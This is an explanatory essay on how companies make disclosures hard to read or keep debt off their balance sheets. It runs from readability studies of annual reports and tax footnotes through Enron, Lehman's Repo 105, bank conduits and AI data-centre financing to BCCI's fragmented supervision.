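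Companies with lower earnings filed reports that were harder to read, but only slightly. On a scale where higher scores mean harder reading, a company with earnings equal to 11% of its assets scored about 0.05 lower than one that broke even, while the standard deviation across all reports was 1.4. Companies that lost money scored 0.16 higher than profitable ones. Li calls the difference in length small too, but the figure in the draft implies that reports from companies with losses were about 20% longer, which is more than 4,000 extra words in a typical report.

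Li had expected a weak result, because an annual report states the year's profit in its tables, where difficult prose can't hide it. Managers would have more to gain by hiding whether the profit will last, which economists measure as persistence. If persistence is 0.8, an extra dollar of profit this year goes with an extra 80 cents next year. Among profitable companies, Li found that persistence was 0.05 lower for a fairly hard report (the 75th percentile) than for a fairly easy one (the 25th), which would reduce the 80 cents to 75. That is about as much as the effect of a similar change in accruals, the accounting entries that separate profit from cash, which earlier research had linked to profits that don't last.

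Li also looked for signs of intent. Managers who hold many unexercised stock options have more reason to delay bad news, and the link between difficult reports and short-lived profits was stronger at their companies. But other tests went against concealment:

- Managers who want to hide bad news should also write difficult reports when losses are likely to continue. Li found little evidence that they do.
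- Psychologists have found that liars tend to use fewer words such as "I" and "except". Companies with lower earnings used more of them.
- Difficult reports did not predict lower share returns over the next four years, so investors don't seem to have been fooled. Li writes that the benefit to managers "remains a puzzle".

The draft warns that its research design can't prove causality and that bad news may simply be harder to explain, but its abstract still suggests that managers may be choosing difficult language to hide information. The published abstract reports the correlations without that suggestion.

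Complicated rules could also explain part of the pattern. The reports' Fog scores fell after the SEC adopted plain English rules for prospectuses in 1998, then rose sharply after 2002. Li wondered whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened financial reporting, was responsible. *Lost in the fog*, a study of nearly 200,000 reports over 26 years, found a longer rise. The schooling needed to understand the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) section grew by nearly a month each year, or about two years in all. Companies in general are unlikely to have had more to hide every year for 26 years, so growing requirements or lawyers' growing caution seem a better explanation for the overall trend. But they don't explain why one company's report is harder to read than another's in the same year.

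### When good news is hard to read

The main business-need explanation for Li's results is that bad news takes more explaining. Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017) found a way to test this in *Earnings management and annual report readability*.

A company that expects to earn slightly less than last year can sometimes report a small increase instead by changing its accounting, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. Accountants call this earnings management, and much of it stays within the rules. Lo and colleagues found that the companies most likely to have managed their earnings to beat the previous year had more complex management discussion and analysis (MD&A) sections. If good news were easier to write about, these sections should have been fairly easy to read, since the companies were reporting an increase.

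Lo and colleagues' findings are better evidence of concealment than Li's, because the managers they studied had something specific to hide and no bad result to explain. But researchers have to infer from the reported figures which companies managed their earnings. A company that changed several accounting estimates for good reasons would also have more to explain. Lo and colleagues measured complexity with the Fog index, so Loughran and McDonald's criticism applies to their results too.

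Another study suggests that readability formulas may be measuring something other than difficult prose. Siano and Wysocki counted the numbers in the text of MD&As filed from 1994 to 2017. When they controlled for this count, the link between readability and earnings largely disappeared. Managers with good results may quote more figures.

### Complexity that informs and complexity that conceals

A drug company explaining a clinical trial will use long words whether or not it has anything to hide. In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) tried to separate the complexity that managers add from the complexity of the subject.

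Bushee and colleagues used earnings conference calls, in which managers present the quarter's results and then answer questions from financial analysts. Managers may want to confuse their listeners, but analysts have little reason to. If the analysts also use complicated language, the subject is probably complicated. The researchers therefore used the analysts' language as a benchmark. They classified complexity in the managers' language as information if the benchmark could predict it, and the rest as obfuscation.

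In an invented example, managers usually score three points higher on the Fog index than the analysts on the same call. Managers at a drug company and at a chain of shoe shops both score 18, so the index alone would rate the two companies as equally difficult. The drug company's analysts score 15, so its managers score as expected and none of their complexity counts as obfuscation. The shoe chain's analysts score only 11, so its managers would be expected to score 14, and the other four points count as obfuscation.

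The study covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) digest. As Bushee and colleagues expected, the two parts had opposite relationships with information asymmetry, the gap between what some investors know and what others know. The gap was smaller when managers' extra complexity was informative and larger when it was obfuscation. Investors who fear that others know more are less willing to trade, and Arnold puts the resulting fall in liquidity (how easily investors can buy and sell the shares) at up to 12%.

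Huang and Bushee (2019) later found support for this distinction in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*. Calls with more obfuscation came before weaker earnings growth, while calls with more informative complexity came before stronger growth. Managers often know more than anyone else about the next few quarters, so we would expect this pattern if some of them were hiding bad prospects.

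However, the obfuscation measure includes all the complexity that the benchmark fails to predict, so a manager who always speaks in long sentences would score as obfuscating on every call. The measure can also miss obfuscation, because analysts who follow a company for years may pick up its jargon. The method would then treat the jargon as information, even if managers had invented it to confuse people. The study therefore shows that some complexity is not explained by the subject and is associated with less informed investors, but it doesn't establish that managers intended to confuse them.

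A regulator could use a similar benchmark, comparing a company's filing with those of others in the same business, but it would need to be sure that the others weren't obfuscating too.

### Measuring complexity with language models

The studies described so far rely on the Fog index or on counts of words and numbers. With a language model, researchers can more directly measure how hard a filing is to understand. They can give the model a filing, ask it questions with known answers and count its mistakes, or have it shorten the text as far as possible without losing any facts. Familiar long words such as "corporation" would no longer make a filing look difficult, and a padded report would no longer score the same as an equally long one full of information.

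Better measures like these could change the size of the effects found in earlier studies, particularly those that used the Fog index, but they could not show why a manager wrote a difficult paragraph. If a model finds half of a report redundant, the manager may have wanted to hide something, or the company's lawyers may have copied last year's text. To tell which, researchers would still need something like the analysts' benchmark or an observable motive, such as stock options.

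A score based on a model's mistakes could also mislead an overseer, because it would probably understate how much a filing's length hinders a human reader. A model processes page 300 as easily as page one, but an examiner may never get that far.

### Tax notes that give little away

Investors are the main audience in all these studies. A tax authority reads the same reports for a different purpose, and a company may want to inform investors without helping the tax authority.

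Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders learn about a company's tax affairs mainly from the tax footnote in its accounts. *An Examination of the Impact of Tax Avoidance on the Readability of Tax Footnotes* (Inger, Meckfessel and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that avoided more tax than the median for their industry and year with those that avoided less. Within the high-avoidance group, companies that avoided more tax wrote footnotes that were harder to read. The low-avoidance group did not show this pattern.

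Investors seem to have approved of the hard-to-read footnotes. Among the heaviest avoiders that had them, the ratio of market value to asset value was 12.4% higher than at companies near the median, while heavy avoiders with clear footnotes were worth less. Inger told Harbert College, her business school, that the footnote "can be viewed as a roadmap" for the US Internal Revenue Service, and that investors will accept less transparency to keep it from the agency. In a release from the American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal, the researchers describe the unclear footnotes as "efforts to conceal tax planning from the tax authority".

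The data don't fully support that description. Companies that avoid a lot of tax tend to have more complicated tax affairs, so even an honest account of them would be harder to read. The premium that investors paid is more suggestive, because they have no reason to pay extra for a confusing footnote in itself. But they might have been paying for skilful tax planning that is difficult to describe. The IRS also receives the company's tax return and can demand its records, so an unclear footnote can only deprive it of hints about where to look. The study of footnotes doesn't show whether this leads to fewer or smaller tax adjustments.

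Nguyen (2018), in *Tax Avoidance and Financial Statement Readability*, tested whether tax avoidance makes financial statements harder to read. Across all companies the results were inconclusive, but companies that avoided a lot of tax had statements that were harder to read. Nguyen then used the 1997 US "check-the-box" rule change, which let companies choose how many of their subsidiaries were classified for tax and gave them new ways to avoid it. No company controlled the timing of the change, so a difference that appears afterwards is less likely to be a coincidence. Nguyen concluded that tax avoidance probably does make statements harder to read. The test doesn't show that managers intended this effect, because new tax planning also gives them more to explain. However, the link was stronger at companies that were more likely to face a tax audit, which is more consistent with concealment.

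### Subsidiaries missing from the list

Companies can also obscure their affairs by leaving things out of their filings. Researchers usually can't detect omissions because they see only what a company disclosed. *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2018) compares public filings with confidential tax records to find them. Three of the four researchers worked at the IRS, one full-time and two part-time, so they could analyse the records on the agency's computers.

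US listed companies must name their significant subsidiaries, and the country where each is registered, in a list called Exhibit 21. A subsidiary is significant if, for example, it holds more than 10% of the group's assets. Companies must also report every foreign subsidiary they control, whatever its size, to the IRS on Form 5471. These filings are probably close to complete, because the penalties for failing to file are heavy and the public never sees the form.

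Dyreng and colleagues compared the two lists for 2005 to 2013, across more than 125,000 combinations of company, country and year. They counted an omission when the tax records showed a significant subsidiary in a country and Exhibit 21 listed none there. The omission rate was 1.56% for tax havens and 0.31% for other countries. After adjusting for other differences between companies and countries, a tax haven location still raised the rate by about 0.67 percentage points, slightly more than the overall average rate of 0.6%. The increase was about three times as large for small havens such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as for havens with substantial economies, such as Ireland and Singapore.

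The sample seems to include countries where a company's subsidiaries were too small to need listing. If so, the omission rate among those that had to be listed would be higher than these small percentages. Over the nine years, 15% of companies left out a significant subsidiary at least once. The method would also miss a company that listed one subsidiary in Bermuda and left out five others there.

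Neither cost nor carelessness easily explains the omissions. Adding a name and a country to a list costs almost nothing, and careless omissions should be as common for subsidiaries in Germany as in Bermuda. The disclosure rule might explain some omissions, however. It measures a subsidiary's assets after subtracting what companies in the same group owe each other, and subsidiaries in tax havens often hold loans to other parts of the group. If the tax records counted those loans, some subsidiaries that looked significant to the researchers may not have been significant under the rule, and the company could legally have left them out.

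Companies most likely made these omissions to avoid attention from the press and the public. Dyreng and colleagues point out that the IRS already had the information, so fear of more IRS scrutiny was probably not the reason. Companies with more media coverage were more likely to leave out subsidiaries in tax havens, but not subsidiaries elsewhere. The researchers knew of no company that the SEC had ever fined for an incomplete list. The expected penalty in the deterrence formula was therefore close to zero, so even a small gain in reputation would have made an omission worthwhile.

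Public pressure can also lead companies to disclose more. Dyreng and colleagues recount that about half of the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, once failed to disclose some of their subsidiaries. After the charity ActionAid publicised this, nearly all of them complied within two years, although the maximum initial fine was only £1,000.

Companies with omissions were also 8.5 percentage points more likely to have corrected their accounts at some point in the nine years (the average was about 34%) and 5.9 points more likely to have received a comment letter from the SEC (the average was about 71%). It isn't clear from these figures which came first. The published version (2020) is more cautious than the draft. In it, Dyreng and colleagues stress that omissions are rare and that most companies seem to comply, but they still argue that tax havens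 and media attention make omissions more likely.

Foreign tax authorities, as well as the IRS, may influence what US companies disclose. Since large companies began reporting their profits country by country to tax authorities, foreign governments have learned more about where US companies earn their money. Grant and Rego (2024) predict that US companies will respond by disclosing less publicly about their foreign operations, because the new reports make a foreign tax audit more likely. If that is right, requiring companies to give regulators more information privately could reduce what the public learns.

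Dyreng and colleagues suggest that regulators compare public filings with private data and focus on companies where the two disagree. The IRS could do this easily, because it holds companies' Form 5471 filings and Exhibit 21 is public. But the SEC is responsible for enforcing Exhibit 21, and only IRS staff and contractors can see Form 5471.

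## Off-balance-sheet vehicles, from Enron to AI data centres

A company that leaves a Bermuda subsidiary off its public list must still include that subsidiary's debts in its accounts. It can avoid this by instead setting up an entity that accounting rules do not count as a subsidiary. The entity's debts are then off-balance-sheet, meaning the company does not record them as its own in its main accounts. This can be true even if the company has promised to repay them.

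### How a vehicle keeps debt out of the accounts

Accountants normally combine the accounts of a company and everything it controls, which is called consolidation. A special purpose vehicle, the kind of entity that issues the notes in a securitisation, is left out if it counts as independent. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), a US company could treat a vehicle as independent if an outside owner controlled the vehicle, invested at least 3% of the value of its assets and kept that money at risk throughout.

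In an invented example, a company has $100 million of assets, $60 million of debt and $40 million of equity, which is what would be left for shareholders after it paid its debts. It wants a $100 million plant. It could borrow the money and buy the plant itself, or a vehicle could buy the plant with $97 million from lenders and $3 million from an outside investor, and rent it to the company. The vehicle's lenders may want the company to guarantee the loan. The table shows what the company reports in each case, and who loses if the plant is worth only $70 million.

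| | Company borrows directly | Vehicle borrows, company guarantees the loan | Vehicle borrows, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's reported debt | $160m | $60m | $60m |
| Debt per dollar of equity | $4.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Company's loss | $30m | $27m | $0 |
| Outside investor's loss | – | $3m | $3m |
| Lenders' loss | $0 | $0 | $27m |

The company reports the same debt with or without the guarantee, but with the guarantee it bears 90% of the loss. A reader can tell whether there is a guarantee only by finding it in the notes to the accounts or in the contracts.

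Off-balance-sheet vehicles can also protect lenders or let several companies own a project together, so the existence of one is weak evidence of intent to avoid scrutiny. Better evidence includes who would bear the losses, whether a plain loan would have done the same job more cheaply, what outsiders could find out about the vehicle, and what insiders wrote about its purpose.

### Enron's partnerships

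The US energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. That October, its board had set up a committee, made up of Powers and colleagues, to investigate the company's dealings with partnerships run by its own staff.

One of the vehicles, Chewco, began as a way to keep a partnership's debt off the books. Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. Because control was shared, Enron did not have to report JEDI's debt. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS, so it needed a new partner. It helped Michael Kopper, who worked for its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to create Chewco. Enron and Kopper couldn't find an investor to provide the 3% outside equity that accounting rules required, so they financed Chewco almost entirely with debt, and Enron still left JEDI out of its accounts.

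In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and a similar failure at another vehicle. This added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000 and cut its reported profit by between 10% and 28%.

Powers and colleagues could not establish why Chewco broke the rule. They point out that anyone acting in Enron's interest had every reason to comply, because complying would have achieved the same result legally. If Kopper had found an independent investor for a small share of the money, Enron could have kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet, and readers of its accounts would have been little better informed.

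Enron used other vehicles to hide losses. It owned stakes in other companies and had to report a loss when those stakes lost value. Vehicles called Raptors promised to cover these losses, but their main asset was Enron's own shares, or contracts to receive them. If a stake fell in value by $40 million (an invented figure), the Raptor would owe Enron $40 million, and Enron would record a gain that cancelled the loss. But the Raptor could pay only with what Enron had given it, so Enron was insuring itself. If Enron's share price fell at the same time, the Raptor might be unable to pay.

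In the last two quarters of 2000, the Raptors supplied $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. By March 2001, two of them could no longer cover what they owed. Enron would have had to report a loss of more than $500 million, but just before the quarter ended it transferred over $800 million of contracts for its own shares to the Raptors. Enron closed the Raptors in September and announced a $544 million charge in October. Powers and colleagues believe that transactions of this kind inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year.

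Enron's public filings contained a good deal of factual information about the partnerships, which its lawyers and auditors had approved. But Powers and colleagues call the disclosures "obtuse" and attribute this to an effort to avoid revealing Fastow's financial interest and to play down the significance of the transactions. If they are right, the disclosures were obfuscation in the strict sense.

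The professional fees for creating this complexity were low. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. The partnerships cost Enron far more, because Fastow took at least $30 million from them and Kopper at least $10 million. In one case, Fastow's family foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months. Some of the opacity therefore worked in Fastow's favour against Enron's own board, which did not know how much he was earning.

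The committee could not compel anyone to talk and saw only some of Andersen's papers, and Fastow and Kopper declined to answer most questions. One of its three members had sat on Enron's board, so he took no part in the committee's judgements about the board. Its conclusion that many of the largest transactions were "apparently" designed to improve the financial statements rests mainly on how those transactions worked. But the structure of the Raptors is strong evidence by itself, because insurance has no obvious business use if only the insured party can pay the claims.

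### Lehman's Repo 105

The bankruptcy examiner for Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, had much better access to insiders' emails. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes a way of taking debt off the balance sheet without an outside vehicle.

Investment banks borrow through repos, in which a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. A repo is effectively a loan, so the bank normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the debt. Lehman used a version it called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than lenders usually required. It recorded the transaction as a sale because of the larger margin.

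Suppose a bank has $300 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 15. Just before the quarter ends, it hands over $42 billion of securities for $40 billion in cash and uses the cash to pay off other debts. If it records the deal as an ordinary repo, the securities stay on its balance sheet and a new debt replaces the old ones, so leverage stays at 15. If it records the deal as a sale, the securities leave its balance sheet, and it adds only a $2 billion asset for its right to buy them back. Assets fall to $260 billion and leverage to 13. A few days into the new quarter, the bank borrows $40 billion and buys the securities back, and its leverage returns to 15.

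Valukas gives the actual figures for Lehman's last three reports. They use net leverage, which leaves out some low-risk assets.

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6bn | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1bn | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4bn | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its working papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated a 0.1 change in net leverage as significant, and Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9.

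Lehman could have raised the same cash for less with ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same trading partners, so a need for funding doesn't explain why it chose Repo 105. The timing also suggests that the purpose was to improve its quarter-end accounts. Lehman had $23.6 billion of these transactions outstanding on 13 February 2008, $49.1 billion when the quarter ended on 29 February, and $26.2 billion on 13 March.

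Lehman's emails leave little doubt that it used Repo 105 to make its balance sheet look smaller. In February 2008, a manager who needed to cut his division's balance sheet by another $2 billion, through Repo 105 or real sales, told a colleague that "cost is irrelevant". Another employee called Repo 105 "basically window-dressing". Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, described it as "another drug we r on". Martin Kelly, the financial controller, told Valukas that the transactions had no substance and that he had warned two successive chief financial officers about the risk to the firm's reputation.

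Lehman also had internal rules, which it broke, that capped its total use of Repo 105 and limited how far that use could rise above its daily average at the end of a quarter. A former controller said that these rules ensured a legitimate business purpose. Valukas found no witness who could explain them in business terms and concluded that their only apparent purpose was to keep the transactions "under the radar".

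In May 2008 the Reserve Bank of Australia, a possible trading partner, asked why Lehman used Repo 105. One Lehman employee reported that a colleague preferred to give a vague reason, and added that "the more people that know the truth, the more dodgy it can be". Another replied that the practice was perfectly legal.

Repo 105 is easy to explain. Lehman concealed it less through complexity than by withholding information and, according to Valukas, by falsely stating in its accounts that it treated all repos as loans. Kelly said that even a careful reader of the filings could not have discovered it. The board, the credit rating agencies and government regulators did not know about it. The legal route was the most complicated part. No US law firm would give an opinion that the transactions were sales, so Lehman sent securities to its London subsidiary and relied on an opinion under English law.

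Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims over the missing disclosure, which is a lower bar than a court's finding, but he did not decide whether Repo 105 broke the accounting rule. Brian Bushee, the accounting researcher who studied complexity in conference calls, told his business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that Repo 105 was "clearly a dodge". According to the same article, using outside entities to move risks off the books is common and can be legal.

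### Bank conduits before 2007

Enron and Lehman mainly misled investors and rating agencies. Large banks used vehicles to reduce a requirement that their supervisors imposed.

These vehicles, called conduits, bought loans and mortgage securities. They raised the money by selling commercial paper, IOUs that usually fall due within days or months. To reassure buyers, the bank that sponsored a conduit promised to provide cash if the conduit couldn't sell new paper to repay the old.

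Supervisors require a bank to fund part of its assets with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses. A bank that kept $1 billion of ordinary loans on its own books needed about $80 million of capital. If it moved the loans to an off-balance-sheet vehicle called a conduit and gave certain kinds of short-term guarantee, US rules required no capital until 2004 and about a tenth of the normal amount, or $8 million, after that. The bank might have to absorb a $30 million loss on the loans in either case.

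In principle, such a guarantee covered the risk that investors would stop buying the paper, but not the risk that the loans would fail. In practice, the paper fell due so quickly that investors could usually get their money back before the loans defaulted, leaving the bank with the bad loans.

In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that banks had used conduits to securitise $1.3 trillion of assets while insuring those assets with guarantees. The form of these guarantees lowered the banks' capital requirements, and banks with less capital relied on them more. When buyers stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper in August 2007, the banks bore most of the losses.

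The pattern across banks is evidence of motive, even without emails to show it. A bank that wanted to get rid of the risk would not have guaranteed the assets, and one that only wanted short-term funding could have sold its own commercial paper. The saving in capital best explains why banks chose conduits, although conduits may also have attracted buyers who wanted paper with specific assets behind it.

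It is less clear whether the banks concealed anything from supervisors. The rules set a low capital charge for these guarantees, so supervisors knew they existed. The banks exploited a gap in the rules, much as European banks did when they sold structured products as investment funds that the rules classed as "non-complex". Oversight suffered because capital ratios made banks look safer than they were, and because it was hard in 2007 to tell which banks would have to pay for which losses.

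### The accounting change of 2010

After Enron, US rule-makers replaced the 3% test. From 2003, a company generally had to consolidate a vehicle if it would bear most of the vehicle's expected losses. Some banks responded by selling an outside investor a small note that absorbed most of the losses a conduit was likely to suffer. The investor then counted as bearing the expected losses, so the bank could leave the conduit out of its accounts while still guaranteeing it against much larger losses.

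Under a stricter rule that took effect in January 2010, a company must consolidate a vehicle if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. The change also ended an exemption for certain securitisation vehicles. Large US banks brought hundreds of billions of dollars of loans back onto their balance sheets, and supervisors changed the capital rules so that these assets counted towards capital requirements.

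Selling a small note no longer lets a company avoid consolidating a vehicle, because no single percentage decides the result. But the rule now depends on who has power over the vehicle, and a company can often arrange for an outside partner to make the main decisions. It can then avoid consolidation even if it bears a large share of the losses.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Technology companies now use off-balance-sheet vehicles to pay for AI data centres. *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, a 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times, uses Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre built for Meta, as its main example. Meta owns 20% and Blue Owl, an investment firm that specialises in private lending, owns 80%. Bonds lasting about 24 years pay for the project, which spares Meta most of the upfront cost and keeps the debt off its balance sheet.

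When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said it would rent the campus on initial four-year leases with options to extend. It also guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves in that period and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap. In an invented example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion or the cap, whichever is lower. The investors would bear any loss above the cap, so Hyperion falls between the guaranteed and unguaranteed vehicles in the first example.

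The short lease also affects how much debt Meta will report. When a lease begins, a US company records the rent it is committed to pay, including rent for any extension it is reasonably certain to take up. It counts only the part of a residual value guarantee that it will probably have to pay. If the rent were $2.3 billion a year and Meta counted only the first four years, the debt it recorded would be about $8 billion at 6% interest, less than a third of the amount the bonds raised.

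A business need could explain this lease too. AI hardware becomes outdated quickly, and a company unsure how much computing power it will want in 2035 has good reason to value the right to leave. But a company that expected to stay for decades could sign the same short lease to report less debt, and outsiders could not tell from the contract which reason applied.

### What central banks have counted

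Hyperion is one deal among many. In *Leverage in the Data Center Buildout*, a new part of its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the US Federal Reserve added up the commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started. They had also committed more than $2 trillion through residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. By comparison, their reported debt should exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026).

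Accounts differ on whether the $3 trillion total includes debt. Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) includes it, while Barr's speech and Lichtenberg's article leave it out. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the unstarted leases at just under $1 trillion in the second quarter, and the amounts it gives for each type of commitment add up to about $3 trillion without debt, so Barr's version is probably right.

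The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, and the Fed warns that it is "not directly comparable" with debt because it includes future payments at full value. For example, $1 trillion paid in equal yearly amounts over 15 years is worth about $690 billion today at 5% interest. Some of the contracts are for electricity and computing power that the companies will use. The companies may also never have to pay anything on many of the guarantees.

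Other official bodies have become more worried over the year. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, said the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. In June, the BIS's annual report called the financing opaque, according to *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability* (Shivam, 2026). In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS bulletin, said a growing share of the investment came from long-term debt and "complex off-balance sheet arrangements". In November, the Bank of England put the largest data-centre operators' exposure at more than $4 trillion and called the financing "complex, circular and opaque", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. The $4 trillion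 figure seems to include ordinary debt.

### The case for the companies

The companies publish their lease commitments, contracts and guarantees, so the Fed could count them. Investors in Lehman had no such figures. The rating agencies also know about the arrangements, and analysts at Moody's say that the future leases will go on the balance sheet when they begin. Leaving them out until then is ordinary accounting. A tenant who signs a lease on a flat that is still under construction has a commitment, but doesn't yet have the flat or owe any rent.

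The Moody's argument applies only to the leases, which are about a third of the total. The guarantees and purchase contracts do not turn into leases when a building opens, and most of their value may not appear as debt unless something goes wrong. Leases with a short initial term may also add much less to the balance sheet than the buildings cost.

Besides improving the accounts, the vehicles raise money from outside investors to pay for the data centres. Blue Owl owns 80% of the Hyperion vehicle, whereas Chewco could not find an outside investor for 3%. Long-term investors such as life insurers often want steady income for decades, so both the companies and the investors could have business reasons for the structure.

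Even the Fed does not see the structures only as a danger. According to Schroeder, its report says that the largest companies could absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system, although their own losses could be "substantially larger" than their reported debts suggest. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Barr was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited. He worried more that investors who had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell them all at once.

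### How AI financing compares with the earlier cases

| | Enron | Lehman's Repo 105 | Bank conduits | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the losses | Mostly Enron | Lehman | Mostly the banks | Technology companies up to the limits of their promises, investors beyond that |
| Use apart from the accounts | None for the Raptors | None that cheaper repos lacked | Some extra access to funding | Outside money for real buildings |
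| What outsiders could learn | Facts about the deals, but not what they meant | Nothing | That the guarantees existed | Totals for each company, less about each deal |
| Evidence of purpose | How the deals worked, some witnesses | Emails and witnesses | Pattern across banks | Press reports, no internal documents |

AI financing most resembles the conduits. In both, a strong company makes a promise that lets a vehicle borrow more cheaply, and the company's main accounts show much less than it could lose. The Fed describes arrangements that let large companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets", according to Lichtenberg. An important difference is that conduit investors could leave within weeks, while Hyperion's bondholders must wait about 24 years or sell to someone else. A sudden refusal to lend would therefore not force Meta to repay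 the debt, though new projects could still lose their funding overnight.

The arrangement that Barr calls circular financing also bears some resemblance to the Raptors. Chip makers and large cloud companies have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, which spend some of the money on the investors' own products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales but has received only its own cash back, plus shares in the start-up. If demand for AI falls, the shares lose value just as the start-up stops ordering. The Raptors failed in the same way, when Enron's investments and its own share price fell together. However, the start-ups are independent businesses with real customers and the chips do useful work, whereas the Raptors had nothing to sell.

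Lehman's practice has the least in common with AI financing. Lehman used it to improve one quarter's accounts and reversed the transactions about a week later, whereas companies build data centres for long-term use. No one has alleged that these companies described their commitments falsely.

The evidence that companies choose these structures for appearances is thin but worth following up. Business Standard reports that some off-balance-sheet deals are designed to take pressure off technology companies' credit ratings, and mentions a $32 billion SpaceX deal to fund access to chips. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) describes debt structures that "mask real risk". Neither cites an internal document comparing a vehicle with a plain loan, the evidence that settled the matter at Lehman. The cost test is also less useful here, because a vehicle that pays more interest than Meta would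 might be paying to hide debt or fairly compensating bondholders for their risk.

Even with full disclosure by the seven companies, an overseer would struggle to tell who would lose money if a particular project failed. Developers use the leases to borrow, and the riskiest parts of that debt go to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders, according to Lichtenberg. The largest US bank groups also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. The Social Europe commentary *After the AI Bubble Bursts* says too little is known about how risky the middle layers of this debt are or who holds them. Barr likewise said that opacity can make a selloff worse "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

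None of the Fed's five previous stability reports, going back to 2024, had a section on data-centre financing. Complexity may not be the reason for the delay, since the sums were much smaller then. But adding up published totals was the easier task. The Fed says private lending makes the full amount of AI debt harder to measure, and its staff would have to read the contracts deal by deal to find out who has guaranteed what to whom.

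## Whether complexity defeats auditors, examiners and rule-makers

The Federal Reserve could add up the technology companies' commitments because the companies had published them. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) gave its overseers far less information, and its history is probably the strongest evidence that a complicated structure can defeat supervision.

### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

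BCCI operated in 73 countries and had about a million depositors. Regulators closed it in July 1991, after frauds involving billions of dollars. Kerry and Brown (1992), in *The BCCI Affair*, a report to the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, concluded that the bank's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had designed the bank's structure specifically to evade regulation.

BCCI was incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it from London. According to *The Regulators*, the report's chapter on supervision, every authority had a reason to treat the bank as another authority's responsibility.

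| Overseer | Why it did not see the whole bank |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | BCCI did no banking business there |
| Cayman Islands | The authorities did not regulate the banks they licensed |
| Bank of England | It treated BCCI as a foreign bank |
| US Federal Reserve | It had no authority over BCCI's US branches, which individual states had licensed |
| Ernst & Whinney (auditor) | It did not audit the Cayman bank |
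| Price Waterhouse (auditor) | It did not audit the holding company or the Luxembourg bank until 1987 |

In a hypothetical case where the books of BCCI's Luxembourg bank showed a $100 million deposit at its Cayman bank, the Luxembourg auditor could ask for a letter confirming the deposit but could not check whether the Cayman bank still had the money. The Cayman auditor could inspect the Cayman bank's books but not the Luxembourg bank's record of the deal. BCCI's chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, testified that anyone who knew only one company's position could get half a picture.

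The best evidence of intent is that BCCI's own staff largely ignored the boundaries between its companies. According to *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the report, the liquidators found that the group had operated in several respects as a single entity. Managers would have had a reason to keep the companies apart if the separation had met a business need.

However, BCCI's structure did not fool John Heimann, New York State's chief banking regulator, when it tried to buy a New York bank through a front man in the mid-1970s. Heimann found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts. He concluded that nobody could determine its true finances and stopped the application. He could assume the worst, like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, because BCCI needed his permission.

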